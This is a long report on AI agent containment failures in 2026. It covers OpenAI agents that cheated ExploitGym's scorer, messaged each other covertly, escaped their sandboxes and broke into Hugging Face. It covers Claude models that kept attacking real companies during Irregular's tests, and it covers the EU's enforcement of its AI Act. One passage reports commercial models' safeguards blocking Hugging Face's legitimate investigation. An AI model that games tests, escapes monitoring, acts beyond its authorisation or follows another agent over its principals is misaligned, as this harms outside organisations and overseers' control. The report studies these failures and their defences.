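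China took the firmest action. In March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office computers. People who described the notices to Bloomberg said they varied. Some required staff who had already installed the software to tell their superiors, who would have it checked and possibly removed. Others only required approval in advance. Some employees could not install it even on their own phones if they used the company's network, and one person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel.

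Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and two of the government bodies it contacted did not immediately reply. Parashuraman (2026), writing for Reuters, could not immediately verify Bloomberg's account. The public measures were milder than those Bloomberg described. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published safety guidelines and that the central bank warned about AI in finance.

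Nobody seems to have published figures on how many installations the offices removed or whether their staff used OpenClaw less. An employer that owns the computers and runs the network can search for a program and discipline people who keep it, so the bans may well have worked inside those offices. The bans didn't apply to the rest of the country, where Tencent and JD.com were releasing their own OpenClaw apps. Cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering subsidies worth millions of yuan to companies that built on OpenClaw.

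### Where a regulator could step in

A regulator that wanted to restrict OpenClaw at home as well as at work would struggle to find someone to give the order to. The OpenClaw Foundation could change or withdraw the official version, but the licence allows anyone to keep, alter and share a copy, and by 2 March there were 47,700 modified or duplicate versions on GitHub. The agents' owners are private individuals in many countries, and from outside, much of what an agent does looks like its owner using email or a browser.

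The companies that supply the models are easier to reach. Anthropic or OpenAI could refuse requests from OpenClaw, and a government could order them to. Owners could then switch to another company's model or run a downloaded one themselves. Some would find this less convenient or get worse results, but their agents would stay connected.

Limits could also be enforced through forums. Moltbook now belongs to Meta, which has offices and assets that a court can reach, and the site's shutdown in February stopped agents from meeting there. If it closed again, the agents' owners could set up another forum or connect the agents directly through A2A.

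The most practical target may be OpenClaw's default settings. Many people never change a program's defaults, so a safer official version would protect many owners even if experts kept using their own copies. The foundation released OpenClaw 2.0 on 30 August 2026 with a simpler installation and a new interface, but the sandbox for running untrusted code is still off by default.

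## OpenAI's models that were barred from the internet and from each other, 2026

In 2026, the same year that owners connected their agents to Moltbook, OpenAI was training and testing agents that it meant to keep off the internet and apart from one another. Agents got around both limits, and in July some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### What the rules were

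Each agent worked in a sandbox, and OpenAI set the limits task by task. It turned off internet access for many of these training runs and tests. Most agents were also supposed to work alone. For a minority of tasks, OpenAI turned on a collaboration tool that let an agent start other agents, give them part of the work and exchange messages with them.

Sandboxes that were otherwise offline could still reach one shared service, which supplied software packages, the ready-made code that most programs depend on. OpenAI ran the service inside its own network so that the sandboxes wouldn't have to contact public download sites. Keeping the models off the internet and apart from one another therefore depended on this service being secure. In 2016 Babcock and colleagues wanted containers to stop simultaneous experiments from communicating, which is hard to guarantee when the experiments all use the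 same service.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in software. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Most of the damage came from agents running on a research model of similar size that OpenAI never intended to release.

### From the first signs to the full account

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, which supplies most of these dates.

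| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The package service fails under the agents' activity; OpenAI opens a security incident and rebuilds the service |
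| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents are online and exchanging messages again |
| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
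| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role to the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full account |

OpenAI's staff had three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June, responders identified the improvised message board that the agents were using. But the leaders who handled the outage eight days later were unaware of the board or didn't grasp its significance. They treated the problem as a break-in to one service, closed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the service, which wiped the agents' messages as a side effect.

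The two companies made the connection by comparing their findings. While investigating its own alert, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. By then, nine days had passed since agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI was slow to give the public details. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to ask for more information, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop.

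### How far the agents got

At Hugging Face, agents ran commands on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 events in the attacker's log. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used somebody's account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name.

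On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, including some belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or on its products.

Some of the agents active that day ran on a different unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next major model. These agents used material that earlier agents had left behind. Separating agents therefore also requires cleaning up thoroughly after each run, another item on Babcock and colleagues' list.

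METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. They identified 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

### What the agents were after

ExploitGym hides a short piece of text in each task, and a model proves it succeeded by producing that text. Agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), a summary of the investigation by one of its authors. They spent the following days trying to get the automated scorer to accept their answers. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

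Breaking into another company did not improve the agents' scores. They had read a public description of ExploitGym, in which the scorer also checks how a model found its answer, but OpenAI's own version didn't check this.

Not every agent took part. Some read the message board, reasoned that what was happening was unethical or clearly wrong, and left. One proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access and invited objections, and another agent objected. A few acted to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI doesn't say how many agents declined. About 500 of the 1,200 on the board didn't join the attack, but some of them may have run out of time or been busy with something else.

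Messages from other agents could also lead an agent to set aside its reluctance. One agent recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, although no person had approved anything. An agent working alone might not have resumed, which is a good argument for keeping agents apart even when each has some scruples.

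### Tasks that nobody could finish

The limits caused some of the trouble. On 8 May, a training task referred an agent to files on Google Drive. The task was impossible because OpenAI had blocked the agent's internet access, and the agent tried to get online. The note of 12 May was also about a file an agent needed and couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant to set impossible tasks, but it says the scale of its training makes it hard to find every faulty one.

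ExploitGym had a similar problem. Its makers suspected that some of its tasks had no solution, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. For each task, the odds of coming up there were therefore about 47 times as high if no model had solved it:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also let some of its models reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure the most they could do. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the message board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and already knew that persistence could cause trouble. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes how the company paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its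 usual tests had missed.

### What training had rewarded

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and some agents earned rewards by going around obstacles. For example, OpenAI told one agent to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent went outside the site, obtained powers it wasn't supposed to have and changed the time. The training system counted this as a success.

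OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. More than two weeks before OpenAI's report, Willison (2026) suspected that training was the key to what went wrong. Nakano and colleagues had already warned in 2021 that training could reinforce a harmful use of web access that a model found by chance.

OpenAI believes the messages also came from training. It had taught its models to cooperate through the collaboration tool, and in rare cases agents without the tool improvised a substitute. Often one agent left a note as a memory aid and another found it, much as in Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment with shared notes. Over the training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

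This explanation fits the evidence, though OpenAI found the pattern by looking back through records. A stronger test would be to train a similar model without the cooperative tasks and see whether it still left messages for other agents. If OpenAI is right, a company that teaches agents to work together on some tasks can't rely on a missing tool to keep them apart on others.

### Safeguards that were off

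OpenAI had run the tests without many of the safeguards in its products because it needed to know how dangerous the model could be. A filter that blocks hacking would make a model look less skilled than it is.

This is a good reason to remove the filter, but not everything else. In its products, OpenAI also gives models written instructions to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding these instructions and the rest of the product's surrounding software reduced models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. The instructions might have lowered the scores a little, but they don't forbid a model from attempting the task.

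These measures wouldn't have been enough by themselves. A hundredfold reduction from 700 agents still leaves seven, and a single agent can post what it finds for others to use. This calculation is rough, because the agents influenced one another and a smaller group might never have started.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flagged signs of misconduct. They covered much of its training and most of the coding agents its staff used, but not these tests. OpenAI says the system in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

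That may well be true, though by then OpenAI knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June an older tool raised an alert, and the people who investigated it correctly identified the test responsible but let the test continue. Stopping it would have required no new technology, so this was probably the easiest of all the failures to avoid.

### What OpenAI changed, and what it cost

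On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and initially cut off all outgoing connections from the research sandboxes. It later removed the package service from that environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model, and it moved the model's weights to restricted storage.

In its longer-term plan, OpenAI assumes that some barriers will fail, so it is putting two independent sets of network controls around risky work, one at the sandbox and one around the larger group of computers. This work is no longer allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a controlled service that supplies stored pages when a task needs them. OpenAI will also have its models attack the barriers regularly to look for gaps.

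In August OpenAI said it now required monitoring of written reasoning in all training runs and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued unless someone decided to stop it. A pause within 30 minutes would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to high-level access across several groups of machines. More capable agents may not give staff 30 minutes to respond, and OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if nobody responds.

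The company is also changing its training rewards so that agents do better if they recognise a broken task, ask for clarification or stop. Other exercises teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, including other agents.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. The company reported significant cost and delays to its research but gave no figure.

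The break-in was only part of the reason for OpenAI's pause. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had judged that Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy committed it to pausing at that level. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also cited "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models when speaking to the journalist Alex Heath, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. The pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety. Tegmark had written in 2023 that no player can pause alone, but OpenAI did so briefly, for part of its work.

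### Hugging Face's case for openness

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called on OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. In a television interview (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026), he said companies should have to disclose cyberattacks by agents. He also wanted outsiders to see the agents' records, including the engineers' requests and each step the agents took, so that they could tell a human mistake from a fault in the AI.

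Delangue also wanted more open models, which anyone can download and run. When his company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of days, and no stolen passwords were sent outside the company.

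When asked about a bill that would let the US government order AI companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, Delangue did not endorse it. He said concentrating powerful AI behind closed doors was no solution, because the attack had come from models OpenAI hadn't released.

His case for disclosure is the stronger of the two. Hugging Face published its account before it knew who the attacker was, which helped OpenAI recognise the connection a few days later. Engineers at other companies can also check their own test systems for similar mistakes once they know what went wrong.

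Open models helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in after the fact, but they wouldn't have kept OpenAI's agents in their sandboxes. They also carry risks because people can download and alter them. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that many people estimate open models are only three to six months behind the closed ones that carried out the attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed a ban on open models but wanted the government to test all models above a certain capability, open or closed, before release.

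Hugging Face and Nvidia both have a commercial interest in this debate. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and Nvidia makes the chips that run them. Days before Delangue's interview, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $13 billion. These interests don't make Delangue wrong about the refusals, which his company described in its first disclosure. But that disclosure was more cautious than he was later, since it said the experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

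A less drastic remedy might be for AI companies to give verified security teams access to models with fewer restrictions. They would need to arrange this before an attack, because a company under attack has little time to prove who it is.

### Human error or a deeper problem

Some security researchers blamed human error and thought somebody might have misconfigured the test environment, according to TechSpot. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, thought people should look at OpenAI's testing methods instead of saying the AI had gone rogue, Mugglehead reports. Delangue also spoke of engineers' mistakes. He compared the agents to a dishwasher, which people trust to run by itself but which causes problems if it leaks or someone puts the wrong product in it.

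OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped through previously unknown weaknesses. People certainly made mistakes, but a simple settings error doesn't explain the escape. That explanation better fits Anthropic's case, in which a test environment that the company believed was offline had internet access. Delangue's comparison to a leaking dishwasher also leaves out the most worrying part, which is that the agents spent days looking for a way into someone else's systems.

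Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone won't be enough as agents improve. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. But OpenAI limited the inquiry to 7–13 July, which excluded the 27 June decision to let the test continue and the training in May and June, where OpenAI itself places the origin of much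 of the behaviour.

Forlini points out that OpenAI's report also leaves out the instructions the company gave the agents. Those instructions would help outsiders judge how clearly OpenAI had told the agents to stay inside the test.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. For the most thorough inquiries, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. That could test OpenAI's theory about cooperation, but it would require a lot of computing power and access to a model that OpenAI has locked away.

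## Anthropic's test environment that was believed to be offline, 2026

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had got online during cybersecurity tests. Some had, and had then entered the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic believed the tests were offline and had told the models so, but nothing blocked their internet access.

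### The arrangement with Irregular

Anthropic runs some of its cybersecurity tests with outside companies, which offer more varied exercises than it could build alone. One of them is Irregular, a Tel Aviv company formerly called Pattern Labs. ComplexDiscovery reports that OpenAI and Meta are also clients, and that investors valued the company at $450 million in 2025.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular built the simulated networks. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring that come with its products, as OpenAI had for its own tests, though the models kept their safety training.

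Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, without saying who misunderstood what. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that some of the company's tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites an unnamed source who said that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures for tests that typically had internet access. Irregular may therefore have supplied its usual internet-connected set-up to a customer that expected an offline one. But Irregular also says the access was unintentional, which sounds more like a mistake in the settings, and the public accounts don't establish which happened.

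### What the review found

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, and the earliest dated from April.

On Monday 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. By 30 July, when it published its report, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. In the most serious incident, a model had accessed a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.

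Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes a fourth incident that the review had missed. It occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for relevant records, and the agent had overlooked some of them. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, which was preparing to investigate. The January date means that neither company noticed for about six months that some of Irregular's tests had internet access.

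Anthropic then searched about 481 million records from many kinds of tests and training. An initial scan found signs of internet access in 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This search was much more thorough than the earlier one, but its result depends on how well Claude recognises misconduct by other versions of itself.

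### How the three models reacted

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models in the July report, carried out four of the six runs. The invented company it had to attack shared its name with a real one. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that it had entered a real company's systems and carried on. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 suspected early on that it had reached the real internet and wrote that, if so, its plan was "NOT okay". It then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it found showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged them. Its actions affected 15 outside systems.

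The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, treated what it found as simulated for most of its run. It stopped when it worked out that a system it had entered was unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic noted that the newest model had behaved best, but warned that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison, because the models had faced different exercises and two of the three had only one run each. The warning was justified, because when Anthropic later restarted the research model from points in its record, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns. Its original decision to stop may therefore have been luck.

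### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the models themselves would be inclined to behave badly. It argued that the models had followed their instructions while holding a false belief that Anthropic had given them. A realistic target wasn't a clear warning either, since good exercises are also realistic.

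This explanation never fitted Opus 4.7 very well, because that model knew its target was real. Anthropic could answer that the model thought the real company was part of the exercise. But the model almost never questioned this assumption, even though it was attacking a company that might not have agreed to take part.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. It now said the models had shown recklessness and biased reasoning that favoured whatever conclusion let them continue.

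Much of the evidence comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of information it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment after only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and changed what it had just seen. At one such point, the model acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 11% of reruns without signs that it was, and 88% with them. Yet it continued to act outside the test in about 45% of reruns whether or not it saw those signs. It abandoned its original route every time only when told explicitly that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same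 plan.

A further experiment suggests that the model had built up momentum. Without a reminder to stay within the named targets, it never stopped. When Anthropic inserted one, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% if it had taken three more turns since.

These experiments have weaknesses. Anthropic used AI systems to classify most of the answers, and an edited record isn't the same as a real situation. The company also found no single cause in its training. But several different methods supported the same conclusion, and Anthropic was revising its account against its own interest in a year when it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

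The operational reading still explains part of what happened. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred offline, and the reminder experiment shows that clearer instructions could have helped. The open connection explains how the models reached real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 kept going once it knew where it was, or why Mythos 5 was so easily convinced that it was in a simulation.

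### Critics and outside reviewers

Some outsiders put more weight on the companies' failures than on the models'. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security welcomed the quick disclosure but was concerned that nobody seemed to have monitored the tests as they ran (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*). He also asked who is responsible when an agent causes harm outside its limits. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said the environment had accidentally given the model false information, "and the model believed it". That was a fair summary of Anthropic's position in July, but the September experiments give reason to doubt that the model believed it.

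Irregular argued that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models could have broken into the poorly protected website involved. This is a reasonable point about the models' skill, but it has little bearing on their judgement, which Anthropic's experiments examined.

Irregular's account drew strong criticism. It traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its three original incidents. It also gives no total for the incidents. Alan Woodward, the Surrey professor who had questioned OpenAI's testing methods, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that an outside reader could not disprove anything in the account. He pointed out that Irregular gave three different reasons for the clash of names: human oversight, the obscurity of the real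 website, and the fact that new websites can appear after a test is designed. Rechecking names before each test, one of Irregular's proposed remedies, would directly solve only the last problem.

As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its investigation of the incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic, which the company announced in September, initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR is allowed to see records from outside the period of the incidents and to speak to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic was also giving METR's researchers the same kind of access to internal systems as its own staff.

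METR did publish a different review that month, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It assessed part of Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models. The review was based only on that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. It therefore does not independently verify Anthropic's account of the incidents, which for now rests mainly on the company's own analysis.

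### A missing barrier and a broken one

OpenAI's agents got past a real barrier, so the remedy is to build stronger ones and keep attacking them to find gaps. Stronger barriers would not have helped Anthropic if someone had still left the connection open. Anthropic needed a person or program to check whether the test environment could reach the internet before the exercise began, which is much less work than building stronger barriers. The same check would probably have found nothing wrong at OpenAI, where the direct route to the internet was closed. Monitoring during the tests could have limited the damage in both cases, because it doesn't depend on knowing in advance how a model will get out.

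### How to check that a test is offline

To verify isolation, testers have to try to break it. A setting labelled "no internet" shows only what somebody intended. A basic check might run as follows:

1. List every machine that the model can use or take over during the test, including its targets.
2. From each of them, try to contact several outside addresses in different ways. Every attempt should fail.
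3. Record the traffic at the edge of the network, both during this check and during the test, to catch any route that the list missed.
4. Repeat the check before each test, because somebody may have changed the settings since the last one.

The first step is easy to get wrong. In Anthropic's case, the open connection was on the machines Claude accessed during the exercise, so checking only the computer where Claude started might have missed the fault.

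Reading records afterwards is a poor substitute. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test records. With six bad runs among 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 4% chance of including even one:

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04

Irregular says that problems usually began late in a run, often after hundreds of turns, and that ordinary security monitors are little help because the models are supposed to attack things. But the connection was open whether or not a model used it, so a network check could have found it before any model misbehaved.

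Live monitoring can work if testers know what to look for. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a test in which it deliberately gave models internet access, and some of them acted outside the test's limits. OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, reports that the institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour.

### Why two organisations find it harder

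Anthropic wrote the sentence telling Claude that it had no internet access, but Irregular ran the network. Each company could do its part as it understood it, and together they could still produce a test that neither intended. A single team can make the same mistake, as OpenAI's leaders did when they missed what their own staff had found, but it can check the settings without another company's permission.

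Time pressure makes careful checks less likely. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations for a customer within 48 to 72 hours, with different settings for different threats. Some simulations need internet access and others must not have it, so the companies have to agree on and record each set-up. Investigating a problem afterwards is also slow if the companies haven't arranged how to share records, which may contain the AI company's secrets or data taken from victims.

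An evaluator's mistake can also affect several AI companies at once. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had reached the internet in the same way, and Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during one of Irregular's tests. Google said the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Irregular had told all the affected AI companies by late July. Anthropic's review, which OpenAI's disclosure had prompted, therefore helped to expose a fault that its competitors shared.

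### What Anthropic and Irregular changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic had spent much of the spring strengthening its own security, and its computing clusters blocked outgoing traffic by default, but this work had not covered tests, especially those run by other companies.

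Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run the tests without internet access by default, and to verify this before each test. Before the real test begins, they should have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They must also confirm that the exercise has a solution, which some of the tasks OpenAI had set its agents did not. A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the test if the model goes out of bounds.

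Under the rules, testers should also change how they describe the limits, writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the first sentence still applies, but the second is false and may encourage a model to treat whatever it finds online as simulated.

Anthropic built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test before they take effect, and says the monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning afterwards for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because it accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

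In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models did better but still took harmful actions often enough to need barriers. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not show how they would behave on the real internet.

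Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review of what models do and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to document each test's set-up more clearly with its customers and to publish a white paper on safe testing. Anthropic has resumed tests with outside partners under the new rules. The rules still allow internet access where a test needs it, after Anthropic and the partner have assessed whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits.

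## The European Union's attempt to enforce its AI Act after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their new testing rules themselves and could relax them again. The European Union's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, is binding on any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for these models through its AI Office. By early December 2026, the Commission had questioned both companies about the summer's incidents and was reportedly preparing formal investigations, but lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applies to tests.

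### What makers of the most capable models must do

Under the Act, a company that puts a model on the market is a "provider." Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

Providers have further duties if a model carries "systemic risk". The definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and could spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market. That effect can come from a model's wide reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

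The main duties for these models are in Article 55, much of which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. A provider must:

- evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of the model, its sale or its use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
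- protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattack

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed a voluntary code of practice that adds detail to the AI Act. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that signatories promise to reassess their risks after a serious incident, report cyber incidents, and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

None of this bars a model from using the internet or exchanging messages with other agents. A company may sell an agent that books train tickets, or one that hands work to another company's agent, as long as it has assessed and reduced the risks. The company could run a dangerous test behind an air gap or allow a closely watched connection, but it would have to be able to justify either choice to the AI Office.

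The Office could still restrict a particular model's connections. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should make clear which safety measures they can demand, and that these might include limits on internet access until a company has fixed the problem. The Commission has not announced any such demand.

### Which incidents a company has to report

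The reporting duty covers only serious incidents. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which requires one of four results: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The firm adds that many of these terms are vague or undefined.

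A break-in at a software company could be reportable because it harmed property or, if it exposed personal data, because it breached fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A case in which an agent left its sandbox and looked around without damaging anything would be hard to fit into any of the four categories. Yet a regulator would learn a lot from it, because it would show that the barrier had failed while there was still time to fix it.

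act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies a little more willing to report, although the facts in a report can still help the Commission build a case.

### The enforcement record so far

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

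By 26 August, the European Union had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later said the requests covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

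She gave this description on 9 October to the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The European Commission had called a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The panel's members include Yoshua Bengio; Jacob Hilton, who led the WebGPT project; and Hjalmar Wijk, one of the outside investigators of OpenAI's agents.

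OpenAI and Anthropic had by then voluntarily given the AI Office some documents. According to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for more detail about the breaches and about whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, four months after the Commission gained its powers and almost five months after the Hugging Face break-in, it had requested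 information and received replies.

The Commission has sounded more confident in public than this record warrants. When reporters asked in September about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

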